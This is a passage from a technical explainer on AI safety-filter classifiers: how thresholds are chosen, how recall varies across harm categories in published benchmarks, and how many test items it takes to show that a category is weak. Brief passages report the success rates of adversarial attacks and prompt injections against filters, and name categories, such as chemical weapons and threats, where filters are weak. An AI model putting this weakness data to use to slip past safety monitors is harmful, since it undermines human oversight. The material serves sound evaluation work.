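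Mistral AI advertises calibrated scores "across diverse benchmarks" for its filter Shieldstral. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested Shieldstral on biological threats, where it tied with the filter WildGuard at its best threshold and scored 0% at its worst. Any filter will catch nothing if the threshold is high enough, so the 0% is a serious problem only if an operator might choose that threshold. But an operator can't infer which threshold to use for biological weapons from good calibration on general benchmarks.

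Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibration, divides a filter's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, it reduced the filter's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. But it only moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5, never across it, so a harm that the filter misses at a threshold of 0.5 stays missed. Calibration makes scores easier to interpret, but the operator still has to choose a threshold.

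### A test of reweighting

Developers can also raise a rare category's scores by giving its examples more weight during training. Cruz Filho and colleagues, whose merged taxonomy is described earlier, weighted each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. With about 1,300 self-harm prompts in a corpus of 97,000, the self-harm weight would be about 8.6. They then trained the same model without the weights.

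| Measure | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm F1 | 0.573 | 0.196 |
| Macro F1, main test set | 0.422 | 0.251 |
| Safe/unsafe recall | 48.7% | 26.0% |
| False-positive rate on harmless prompts | 16.7% | 9.0% |

Without the weights, the filter flagged less content in every category. Its F1 score for self-harm fell by about two-thirds, but the change would have looked like an improvement to someone who checked only false alarms.

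The test used one small model of about four million parameters and one random seed, so a larger filter might depend less on the weights. Still, the effect is probably real, because the weights made a difference of 0.171 in macro F1. The same type of model scored 0.451 in the paper's main comparison, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little.

Retraining may not have been necessary. In theory, weighting positive examples by w multiplies the model's predicted odds by w, so a weight of 8.6 with a threshold of 0.5 has about the same effect as no weight with a threshold of 1/9.6, or about 0.10. Cruz Filho and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for both the weighted and unweighted models. Lower thresholds might have recovered much of the unweighted model's lost recall, but they probably would also have brought back many of the false alarms.

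### What happens when developers tune for F1

Developers often replace the default threshold of 0.5 with the one that gives the highest F1 on a set of labelled messages. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for calibrated scores this threshold is half the best achievable F1. A category with a best F1 of 0.90 should therefore have a threshold of 0.45, and one with a best F1 of 0.30 a threshold of 0.15.

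The proof works by finding when one more flag raises F1. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of flagged messages plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging another message that is harmful with probability p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2p is greater than the current F1, that is, if p is greater than half of it.

For example, suppose a filter scores 100 messages at 0.80, 100 at 0.35 and 800 at 0.05, so about 155 are harmful. Flagging only the first group gives an F1 of 160/255, or 0.627. Adding the second raises it to 230/355, or 0.648, even though 65 of those 100 messages are safe. Flagging everything lowers it to 0.268. Half of the best F1 is 0.324, just below the second group's score.

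The same message can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the other messages in the tuning set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a message with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if that is the highest probability in the set. If the set instead contains many other messages, all with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold rises to 1/3, so the message is not flagged.

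An uninformative classifier, which gives every message the same score, gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. If a share b of all n messages is harmful and the classifier flags c messages, its expected F1 is 2bc/(bn + c), which increases with c. When 1% of messages are harmful, the maximum is only 0.02.

With several categories, the best thresholds depend on which average the developer maximises. Micro F1 pools the counts across categories, so maximising it gives every category the same threshold, half the best achievable micro F1. If that best score is 0.94, the threshold is 0.47, and the filter would never flag a rare harm whose calibrated scores stay below that. Maximising macro F1, defined as the mean of the per-category F1 scores, gives each category its own threshold.

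The earlier four-category example, in which ten of the 2,000 messages are requests about chemical weapons, shows how much these two goals can differ. Suppose the filter can't recognise chemical weapons at all.

| Chemical-weapons label | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never applied | 0.940 | 0.699 |
| Applied to all 2,000 messages | 0.474 | 0.701 |

A developer who tunes for micro F1 will set the threshold so that the label is never applied, while one who tunes for macro F1 will apply it to every message, including all 1,000 safe ones, to raise that score by 0.002.

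Lipton and colleagues saw this happen in a system that labeled research articles with terms from a 26,853-term medical vocabulary. To speed up training, they compressed the word data, which can erase the very rare words that identify rare topics. The predictions looked normal when tuned for micro F1, but when tuned for macro F1, the system applied several very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles.

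| Term | Times predicted | Best F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Adult | 1,063 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
| Penicillanic acid | 1,064 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

The system predicted "platypus" almost as often as "adult". A safety filter that overpredicted a category this much would block so many harmless messages that its developer would soon notice. A weak category that caused only a few percent of false alarms could more easily go unnoticed in a macro-average.

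Tuning on limited data can also lead a developer to pick a threshold that is far too high. If a filter is uninformative about a harm, a harmful message may land among its few highest scores by chance, and flagging only those top messages can then produce a better F1 than flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues show that the chance of this doesn't shrink as the sample grows until there are more than about (1 − b)/b² messages, where b is the share of messages that contain the harm. That is about 9,900 messages for a harm that makes up 1% of the data and nearly a million for one that makes up 0.1%.

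### Shared thresholds, separate thresholds and false-positive budgets

A shared threshold is simple, and it needs the least data because the developer sets only one number. It also makes filters easier to compare, so Cruz Filho and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 even though their filters support a separate threshold for each category. But a shared threshold lowers recall for a rare category with low scores.

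Separate thresholds let an operator tolerate more false alarms for more severe harms. With calibrated scores, the threshold depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the earlier example, a miss was ten times as bad, so the threshold was 1/11. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide allows operators to build their own rules on the category scores, but warns that these rules may need recalibration when OpenAI updates the model. For a filter with a default threshold of 0.5, *opir multitask large v1.0* recommends calibrating thresholds on representative traffic.

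Other filters return only one score for all harms. An operator can still get separate scores from *Llama Guard* by running it once per category, with only that category in its instructions, but 14 categories then take 14 runs per message.

A false-positive budget is the share of safe messages that the operator is willing to flag. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) describes choosing a threshold for unsafe images by taking the one with the highest recall among those that stay within the budget on the tuning data. In the table of invented rates above, a budget of 1% for each category would give thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2. Unlike the F1-optimal threshold, a threshold chosen this way doesn't depend on how common the harm is in the tuning data.

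With 14 categories and a false-alarm budget of 1% each, however, the filter could flag anywhere from 1% to 14% of safe messages, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. An operator who can accept false alarms on only 1% of safe messages in total has to divide that 1% among the categories, and could give the most severe harms a larger share.

A single false-positive limit for the whole filter doesn't prevent it from missing a rare category. *Gate AI* chooses the settings that maximise F1 while flagging at most 1% of safe inputs overall, because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. It then checks which threshold each source dataset would need to reach the same false-positive rate. If those thresholds differ widely, the shared one fits some datasets badly. The same check would work for harm categories if the filter returns a score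 for each.

Using the same false-positive limit for each category also helps to separate poor thresholds from poor recognition. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) limits false positives to 10% in tests of two kinds of misuse: decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps, and injection of malicious instructions. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of decomposition cases and 49% of injections, and Qwen3Guard caught 69% and 24%. The lower recall on injections can't be due to a stricter limit, since the limit was the same, so the filters were worse at telling injections from harmless activity.

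A threshold set to meet a false-positive budget can exceed it on new data. Across 500 repeats of the injection test, each with a random choice of tuning data, the actual false-positive rate was 11%. Some filters also can't meet a strict budget without losing most of their recall. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that 99.8% of the scores from a filter that writes out its reasoning before it answers were practically zero or one. If more than 1% of safe messages share the top score, a threshold can meet a 1% budget only by letting those messages through, along with every harmful message that has the same score. At that budget, the filter kept only about a tenth of its recall.

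The choice of method can also change which filter looks best. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the models that ranked prompts best across all thresholds were not always the best at low false-positive rates. Comparisons can also be uneven because filters that return only a verdict have no threshold to tune, while Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports F1 at the best threshold for filters that return probabilities. An operator who uses *ShieldGemma* at a different threshold should expect a lower F1 than the published one.

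### Tuning without safe messages

All these methods except a fixed default need safe messages in the tuning data. If every message in the set is harmful, lowering the threshold can only improve the safe/unsafe F1, because there can be no false positives. The best threshold then flags everything and gives an F1 of 1.0.

Cruz Filho and colleagues left their thresholds at 0.5 partly because their development set had no harmless prompts. Tuning on it would have improved recall but also increased false alarms on harmless prompts, which they couldn't have measured. The Polish filter described earlier, which flagged every safe text in another test set as crime, shows how bad the result can be. On 333 prompts from the set used to fit its thresholds, flagging everything as crime gives that category an F1 of 0.98, so a more selective threshold could hardly have improved the score.

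The tuning data should also include messages about other harms. The *Llama Guard* paper warns that results can be too optimistic if an evaluator compares a category only with safe messages, because this removes some of the hardest cases. For a child-exploitation threshold, the hard cases would include sexual messages about adults. A developer who tunes without them could choose a threshold that sends many of these messages to the specialist child-protection team.

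## How uneven are current safety filters across harm categories?

Most of the weak categories so far were invented examples, but real filters are uneven too. Several published tests found gaps of 20 percentage points or more between categories. But a low score can also come from the test itself, for instance if its labels are wrong or it defines a harm differently from the filter.

### A weak category that both averages miss

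Some of the most detailed results concern Iris Content Guard, a filter that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. It gives each user request and each assistant response 14 scores, one per harm category (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, *Iris Content Guard*, 2026). The researchers tested it on 3,195 requests (1,479 of them harmful) and 4,338 responses (1,040 harmful). Both the harmful and the safe items included borderline cases. For each filter in the comparison, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of safe items. Iris Content Guard flags an item if any of its 14 scores reaches that threshold.

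The table gives the share of harmful items caught in each category. "Own category" is own-category recall for requests at the same threshold. "Best other model" is the highest result for that category among the seven other models.

| Category | Harmful requests | Caught | Own category | Best other model | Responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 157 | 61.1% | 59.2% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
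| Child safety (non-sexual) | 90 | 73.3% | 68.9% | 58.9% | 94.9% |
| Sex crimes | 87 | 73.6% | 72.4% | 56.3% | 95.2% |
| Self-harm | 93 | 75.3% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 93.2% |
| Cyber offence | 93 | 76.3% | 75.3% | 80.6% | 97.3% |
| Illegal activities | 110 | 76.4% | 66.4% | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 94 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| Violence | 96 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 58.3% | 86.2% |
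| Biological weapons | 130 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Hate and harassment | 113 | 85.0% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 94.9% |
| Sexual content | 96 | 86.5% | 74.0% | 81.2% | 98.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 81.2% | 95.4% |
| Fraud | 88 | 87.5% | 84.1% | 79.5% | 100.0% |
| Coercive control | 120 | 88.3% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| All | 1,479 | 78.6% | 75.3% | | 93.2% |

The filter caught 78.6% of all harmful requests but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. Chemical weapons is the largest category in the test, so rarity can't explain why the overall figure hides this weakness. Because the categories are similar in size, weighting their recalls equally gives an average of 78.9%, almost the same as the overall figure. Without chemical weapons, both averages would be between 80% and 81%. Even if the filter had caught none of the 157 chemical weapons requests, its overall recall would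 have been 72.1%, still above the next-best model's 66.1%.

Requests about chemical weapons seem to be hard for other models too, since none caught more than 65.6% of them. But Iris Content Guard also has a weakness of its own there, because it trails the best other model by more than 4 points on chemical weapons while leading by 19 on biological weapons. The published results use one threshold for all 14 scores, so they don't show whether a lower threshold for chemical weapons alone would help. The weakness doesn't extend to responses, where the filter caught 91.7% of harmful content about chemical weapons. Screening responses as well as requests would therefore catch some of the cases that a request filter misses.

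Of the 1,162 requests that this filter caught, it flagged only 48 solely under a category other than the listed one. Counting only flags under the listed category therefore lowers overall recall slightly, from 78.6% to 75.3%. Nearly half of the 48 requests are listed under illegal activities, where recall falls from 76.4% to 66.4%, or sexual content, where it falls from 86.5% to 74.0%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute these drops to overlap with fraud and sex crimes. Each test item has only one listed category, so some of the apparently wrong labels may be right.

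The F1 comparison was misleading even with all categories combined. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that Ovalle and colleagues prompted to act as a filter, had an F1 of 88.5% on requests, close to Iris Content Guard's 88.8%. But when limited to flagging 5% of safe requests, it caught only 46.6% of harmful ones. By default it flags 8.6% of safe requests, and meeting the stricter limit means missing many more harmful requests because its scores, like those of the reasoning filter described earlier, cluster near zero and one. With a limit of 10%, it catches 87.3%, against 88.6% for Iris Content Guard. The 5% limit may therefore also exaggerate Iris Content Guard's lead in some categories.

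Reflection built both the filter and the test, and the test follows the same policy Reflection used to train the filter. All but one of the other models received that policy in their instructions, which is not equivalent to being trained on it. A panel of language models labelled the responses. The test covers only English conversations without tool use.

### When the overall score ranks filters wrongly

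*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, May 2026) compared 14 filters on 79,331 English texts from four public datasets. It used eight harm categories and counted a harmful text as caught if the filter labeled it unsafe. The table shows the average recall of all 14 filters and the results for three of them.

| Category | Average of 14 | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 4 | EthicalEye |
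|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 97.7% | 81.5% | 41.6% |
| Violence | 71% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 18.6% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89.2% | 32.8% | 48.3% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 77.5% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82.2% | 57.4% | 21.5% |
| Harassment | 54% | 77.8% | 18.6% | 89.5% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76.3% | 12.1% | 92.3% |
| Threats | 43% | 72.6% | 20.5% | 44.2% |
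| All harmful texts | | 84.0% | 33.3% | 60.3% |

EthicalEye, a small model that detects toxic language, has nearly twice the overall recall of Llama Guard 4. It catches most insults and swearing but misses four in five violent texts and more than half of those about self-harm. Llama Guard 4 is weak on insults and swearing, and its overall recall is only 33.3%, but its recall is about 81% for violence and self-harm. EthicalEye still ranks higher under macro-averaging, with a mean recall across the eight categories of 54%, against 42% for Llama Guard 4. An operator who cares mainly about violence and self-harm would therefore choose the wrong filter using either overall recall or the macro-average.

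In this test, the rarest category, self-harm, with 173 texts, was the easiest to detect, and threats were the hardest. But the categories come from different sources. All the self-harm texts come from BeaverTails, which people labelled. Most of the threats and profanity come from RealToxicityPrompts, where Harsh and colleagues counted a text as harmful if an automatic toxicity score exceeded 0.5. That score averages the toxicity of a prompt and of the text that originally followed it, although Harsh and colleagues describe their evaluation as covering only prompts. If the filters saw only the prompts, some of the apparent misses would be harmless prompts with toxic continuations.

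Borderline labels explain part of the low recall. When Harsh and colleagues raised the cut-off for counting a text as harmful from 0.5 to 0.7, Llama Guard 4's overall recall rose from 33% to 50%. Most of that rise came from a change in the mix of texts, because the higher cut-off excluded three-quarters of the harmful RealToxicityPrompts texts, on which the filter does badly. Based on their figures, its recall on RealToxicityPrompts rose only from 22% to about 29%. The same change raised Qwen3Guard's recall on that dataset from 80% to about 89%.

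The filters also have very different false-positive rates. Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the safe texts and Llama Guard 4 about 27%. All the safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, so the benchmark doesn't separately measure false alarms on harmless messages about violence or self-harm. It also can't show whether filters miss catastrophic harms, because Harsh and colleagues removed BeaverTails' items on terrorism and weapons, which they considered matters of security rather than safety.

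### A modest gap in F1 can be a large gap in recall

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, a filter that weighs a harmless and a harmful reading of a prompt without writing out its reasoning. The paper reports the filter's F1 for 14 categories of WildGuardMix, a public dataset. Scores range from 84.85% for social stereotypes and unfair discrimination to 100% for toxic language and hate speech. Overall F1 is 89.09%, so the weakest category appears to be only about four points below the overall score.

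The true gap is probably larger than the F1 scores suggest. The unweighted mean of the 14 category scores is 93.6%, well above the overall F1. The category scores may leave out safe prompts, which would explain the difference. LR-Guard returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so a false alarm doesn't belong to any category. If so, precision is always 100% within a category, and F1 equals 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. An F1 of 84.85% would then correspond to a recall of 73.7%, almost 13 points below the filter's overall recall of 86.6%.

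The formula also roughly indicates how many prompts are in the category, which the table of scores omits. ARBITER, the filter from which LR-Guard learned, scored 86.57% on stereotypes and discrimination. The smallest group that fits both filters' scores has 38 prompts, of which LR-Guard would have caught 28 and ARBITER 29. The difference of nearly two points in F1 may therefore come from a single prompt.

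The contrast between the two categories is still plausible, because slurs are easy to recognise from the wording alone, while a request that relies on a stereotype may sound polite.

### Are severe harms the ones that filters miss?

The evidence is mixed on whether filters do worst on the gravest harms because examples are scarce, and one of the largest tests supports both sides. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also titled GuardSet-X, tested 19 filters in eight domains, such as social media, finance and cybersecurity. The researchers collected more than 150 policies from platforms, companies and regulators and extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from them. Language models then wrote messages that break a rule, each with a similar message that complies, for a total of more than 100,000 items.

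F1 scores varied widely across harm categories, with a standard deviation generally above 10 percentage points. On the items based on Instagram's rules, all filters averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Almost every filter's policy covers hate speech, but rules against impersonation are more typical of social networks, so many of the filters were probably never trained to detect it. This weakness is a real gap for a social network, but not necessarily for a coding assistant.

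Kang and colleagues also compared four generations of Llama Guard across 23 Instagram categories. Average F1 doubled from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth, and child sexual exploitation was among the categories with only modest or inconsistent gains. A developer who tracked only the average would have seen steady progress and could have missed the weak progress on one of the most severe harms.

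Kang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested the five strongest filters against attacks. They took harmful messages that all five had caught and added text designed to make a filter misjudge them. Averaged across the domains, these attacks succeeded in 20% to 93% of cases, depending on the filter. For the items based on the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, they compared eight categories of practices that the Act bans outright, such as subliminal manipulation, with less strictly regulated risks, such as bias in insurance. The attacks worked much less often in the banned categories. Almost none succeeded there against WildGuard, the most robust of the five filters, compared with 31.5% across all the EU AI Act items.

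The pattern held for all five filters. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because the more severe risks have clearer meanings and developers train filters less thoroughly against attacks on the milder ones. The result is good evidence against a general rule that filters are weakest on severe harms. The 14 filters in the previous comparison also detected violence and self-harm at high rates, which supports the same conclusion. However, the attack test leaves out every message that a filter missed from the start, and it shows the severity pattern in only one domain, where "severe" means banned by the Act rather than life-threatening.

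Safety filters differ in how well they detect some severe harms. *SalamahBench* compares the labels from three filters with human labels on Arabic responses from language models. PolyGuard in this table is a filter, not the benchmark with a similar name.

| Harm | Harmful responses | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 4 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 33 | 87.9% | 39.4% | 9.1% |
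| Suicide and self-harm | 60 | 91.7% | 23.3% | 5.0% |

PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of all the harmful responses, so its failure is general and its overall recall would reveal it. Llama Guard 4 caught 81.5% of the English self-harm texts in the 14-filter comparison but only 23.3% of these Arabic responses. The two tests differ in language, kind of text and labellers, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. But it does show that an operator can't assume a filter that detects self-harm well in one setting will do so in another.

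### Weak filters or unsuitable tests?

Item difficulty can change a filter's results more than any other factor in these studies. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a company that sells filters, tested 33 filters and general-purpose models in *BELLS-O*. They used 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They kept only items that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Qwen3Guard 8B, in the mode that also counts "controversial" verdicts as harmful, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones.

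The same filter in the same mode caught only 43.2% of the harmful requests in Reflection's test, even though it could flag up to 5% of the safe ones. Part of the difference arises because Qwen3Guard uses its own built-in definitions of harm. Reflection's test also includes grey-area requests, which are much harder to classify as safe or harmful. PolyGuard's results also varied by test, as it caught 94.3% of the harmful responses in the set by Waibl and colleagues but 6.7% of those in the Arabic set.

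Easy items leave little room for categories to differ. A recall of 94.9% on 1,100 requests means about 56 misses. If all of them were in one category of 100 requests, its recall would be 44%, so the average could hide a serious weakness, but no category could do worse than that. The results may also slightly overstate how well filters detect harm to minors. For ethical reasons, Waibl and colleagues wrote no examples by hand for this category and used more machine-written ones instead. Across their test, most filters did slightly better on machine-written examples, by a median of 2.8 points.

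A filter also loses points if the test's policy is broader than its own. *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark Hu published in July 2026, uses about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and reports misses and false alarms by dataset instead of by harm category. On the six datasets that suit dedicated filters, ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2% of the harmful items, which Hu links to its policy covering only four types of harm. WildGuard missed 10.9%, but its training data overlaps with one of the datasets.

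ShieldGemma will let through a harm outside its policy, which leaves an operator who needs protection from that harm as exposed as if the filter had failed to recognise it. The remedies differ, however. If the policy leaves out a harm, the operator can rewrite the policy or add a second filter, but a filter that fails to recognise a harm its policy includes needs more training or a different threshold.

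Ovalle and colleagues roughly measured how much policy disagreements affect scores. They asked two language models to compare the labels in ten public test sets with Reflection's policy, then removed the items where both found a conflict, about 16% of the total. Iris Content Guard's mean F1 on the request sets rose from 0.816 to 0.941, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.770 to 0.940. Removing these items also changed the ranking of the specialised filters. Shieldstral was marginally ahead of Iris Content Guard on the full request sets, at 0.819, but well behind on the reduced ones, at 0.874. These gains are probably an upper limit for the effect of policy, because the two judges, one of which was DeepSeek itself, may also have removed items that were correctly labelled but difficult.

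Even a single filter's policy can be ambiguous. In the 14-filter comparison, Qwen3Guard ranks first for recall if its "controversial" label counts as harmful. If the label counts as safe, recall drops from 84% to 47% and the filter falls to tenth. Both readings are valid because the label is meant for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Vague categories cause similar problems. In the study that merged twelve hazards into seven, every filter did badly on the broadened "harmful advice" category, which the study attributed to the category's definition.

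Finally, the labels may be wrong. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six datasets without seeing the original labels, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Both models' agreement with the original labels was at least 0.84 on five datasets but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis, where the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. Either the Aegis labels contain more errors or they reflect a different policy from the one the models applied. In both cases, a filter could classify an item correctly and still be marked wrong.

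### Agent actions

There is much less evidence about filters that check what AI agents do. *HINTBench* (2026) tests filters on records of an agent's steps in which the danger arises from the agent's own behaviour rather than from an attack. ShieldGemma 9B caught 0.25% of the unsafe records. When the filters saw only the beginning of a record, both ShieldGemma 9B and Qwen3Guard 8B caught less than 2% of the unsafe ones. The AgentDoG models, designed for agents, caught 91% to 96% but also flagged many safe records.

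The chat filters' recall is so low that they must be weak on nearly every kind of harm in the test, and a single overall score is enough to show this. Category results would be more useful for the AgentDoG models, which catch most unsafe behaviour but may still be weak in some categories.

Two other studies, *ATBench* (2026) and *AgentDoG*, do sort unsafe agent behaviour by the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that followed. But both omit existing filters from this part of their results because the filters didn't follow the required prompt format. So neither study shows whether a filter that checks an agent's commands is better at spotting, for example, a leak of private data than the deletion of important files.

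### Which weaknesses recur?

The studies use different categories, scores and false-positive rates, so their numbers can't be averaged. We can still check whether a category that is weak in one study is also weak in others.

| Harm | Signs of weakness | Signs of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Lowest of eight categories in Harsh and colleagues; lowest of 13 in OpenAI's own figures | None for threats alone |
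| Non-violent crime | Lowest of seven F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 after merging; slightly below average in Ovalle and colleagues | Fraud is among the best request categories in Ovalle and colleagues |
| Child abuse | Two of three filters in *SalamahBench*; most models in Ovalle and colleagues; little progress by Llama Guard in Kang and colleagues | Qwen3Guard in *SalamahBench*; Iris Content Guard on responses |
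| Self-harm | Two of three filters in *SalamahBench* | Highest of eight categories in Harsh and colleagues |
| Chemical weapons | Iris Content Guard on requests | Iris Content Guard on responses |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | Lowest of 14 categories in Islam and colleagues | None for stereotypes alone |
| Identity misrepresentation | Low average in Kang and colleagues | None for this category alone |

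Safety filters are most consistently weak on threats, but both results call for caution. One relies largely on automatic labels, and OpenAI's measure depends on how common each category is in its data. Threats are also hard to judge from one message, since the same words can be a joke between friends.

Child abuse is the most worrying category because the harm is severe and several filters do badly on it, though its definition varies between studies. In Ovalle and colleagues, it covers non-sexual harm, such as isolating a child or concealing abuse, and the best model other than Iris Content Guard caught only 43% of such responses. In *SalamahBench*, it covers sexual exploitation. Iris Content Guard did well on the first and Qwen3Guard on the second, which suggests that filters can learn to detect both, so an operator has good reason to compare filters on this category before choosing one.

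The weak results for chemical weapons, stereotypes and identity misrepresentation each come from a single study. For chemical weapons, this is partly because few tests report the category separately. Waibl and colleagues, for example, combine it with biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Ovalle and colleagues had done the same, Iris Content Guard's recall for the combined category would have been 71.9%, slightly below the 73.3% for child safety.

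## How many test cases does it take to show that a category is weak?

In Reflection's test, Iris Content Guard caught 96 of 157 requests about chemical weapons, or 61.1%, compared with 78.6% of all harmful requests. A different set of 157 requests would have given a somewhat different figure, so an evaluator needs to know how much of the gap could be due to chance before calling the category weak.

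### The uncertainty in one category's recall

A filter's true recall for a category is its recall over all the messages in that category that people might send. The recall observed on a test of n independent items varies from test to test. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is √(R(1 − R)/n), where R is the true recall. If true recall is 80%, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points with 10 items, 5.7 with 50 and 1.8 with 500.

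A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method takes the observed recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and calculates the standard error using the observed recall in place of R. It works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval has zero width when a model gets every item right, as if the result were certain. In their simulations with 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

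Larger tests don't reliably fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the interval contains the true rate when that rate is 0.5%, as with a filter that misses one item in 200. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for small tests. With p for the observed recall and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

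[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval contains every possible value of true recall that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible value.

| Test result | Observed recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons in the four-category example, 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| A perfect small test, 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
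| Iris Content Guard, child safety, 66 of 90 | 73% | 63% to 81% |
| Iris Content Guard, chemical weapons, 96 of 157 | 61% | 53% to 68% |
| Iris Content Guard, all requests, 1,162 of 1,479 | 79% | 76% to 81% |

Chemical weapons is the only one of the 14 request categories whose interval lies entirely below the filter's overall recall of 78.6%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Child safety has the second-lowest score, but its interval includes 78.6%.

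The chemical weapons interval also includes 65.6%, the recall of the best rival models, so the test doesn't show that Iris Content Guard is worse than those rivals. This check is rough because the rivals' scores are uncertain too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models item by item when they have answered the same questions, which removes the variation they share because some questions are harder. The best rivals each caught seven more requests than Iris Content Guard. A rival's lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if Iris Content Guard caught at most one request that the rival missed. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, a test would need about 900 requests to have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of this size.

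### What a perfect score proves

If a filter catches all ten items in a category, its true recall could still be as low as 74%. A filter with that recall would catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The 74% figure is a one-sided 95% bound, which is slightly higher than the lower end of the two-sided interval in the table.

For larger tests, the rule of three gives nearly the same bound without a calculator. If a filter misses none of n items, its true miss rate is probably below 3/n. A filter that catches 30 out of 30 items therefore probably has a recall of at least 90%. The bound rises to 95% for 60 out of 60 and 99% for 300 out of 300.

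*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial or in a subgroup, such as an age group. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they interpret a count of zero. For a filter, the equivalent question is whether the test items were difficult enough, because 300 blunt requests for nerve agent recipes can't show how it handles disguised ones.

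A small test is much better at revealing a severe failure than a mild one. The filter in the four-category example caught one of ten requests about chemical weapons. The interval for its recall in that category, 2% to 40%, is far below its 95% recall for fraud. Ten requests are enough to show that the weakness exists, though too few to measure it precisely.

### How many items does a given gap require?

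Suppose an operator requires a recall of 95% and wants to find out whether a category falls short. The operator accepts a 5% risk of failing a filter that meets the standard and wants an 80% chance, known as the power of the test, of catching one whose true recall is only 90%. The usual approximation for the number of items is:

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the required recall, p₁ is the true recall, and 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.90, the numerator is 0.359 + 0.252 = 0.611. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 150 items.

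Larger gaps in recall take far fewer items to detect. The formula gives 44 items if true recall is 85% and 22 if it is 80%. Exact calculations tend to give somewhat higher numbers because misses come in whole numbers. For 80% recall, the exact figure is 27. If true recall is 50%, five items are enough if two or more misses count as a failure.

An operator needs more test cases to show that a filter is good. Showing that a filter with a true recall of 95% does better than 90% takes about 185 test cases. Comparing two categories with true recalls of 90% and 95% takes about 340 in each category, because both scores are uncertain.

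Many of the categories in Reflection's test have about 95 requests. With that many, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting that a category's true recall is 11 points below the overall figure, but could easily miss a gap of five points.

### Why the lowest score exaggerates the weakness

These calculations assume that the evaluator chose the category before looking at the results. In practice, people often look at the whole table and pick the category with the lowest score, which tends to be below that category's true performance because of chance.

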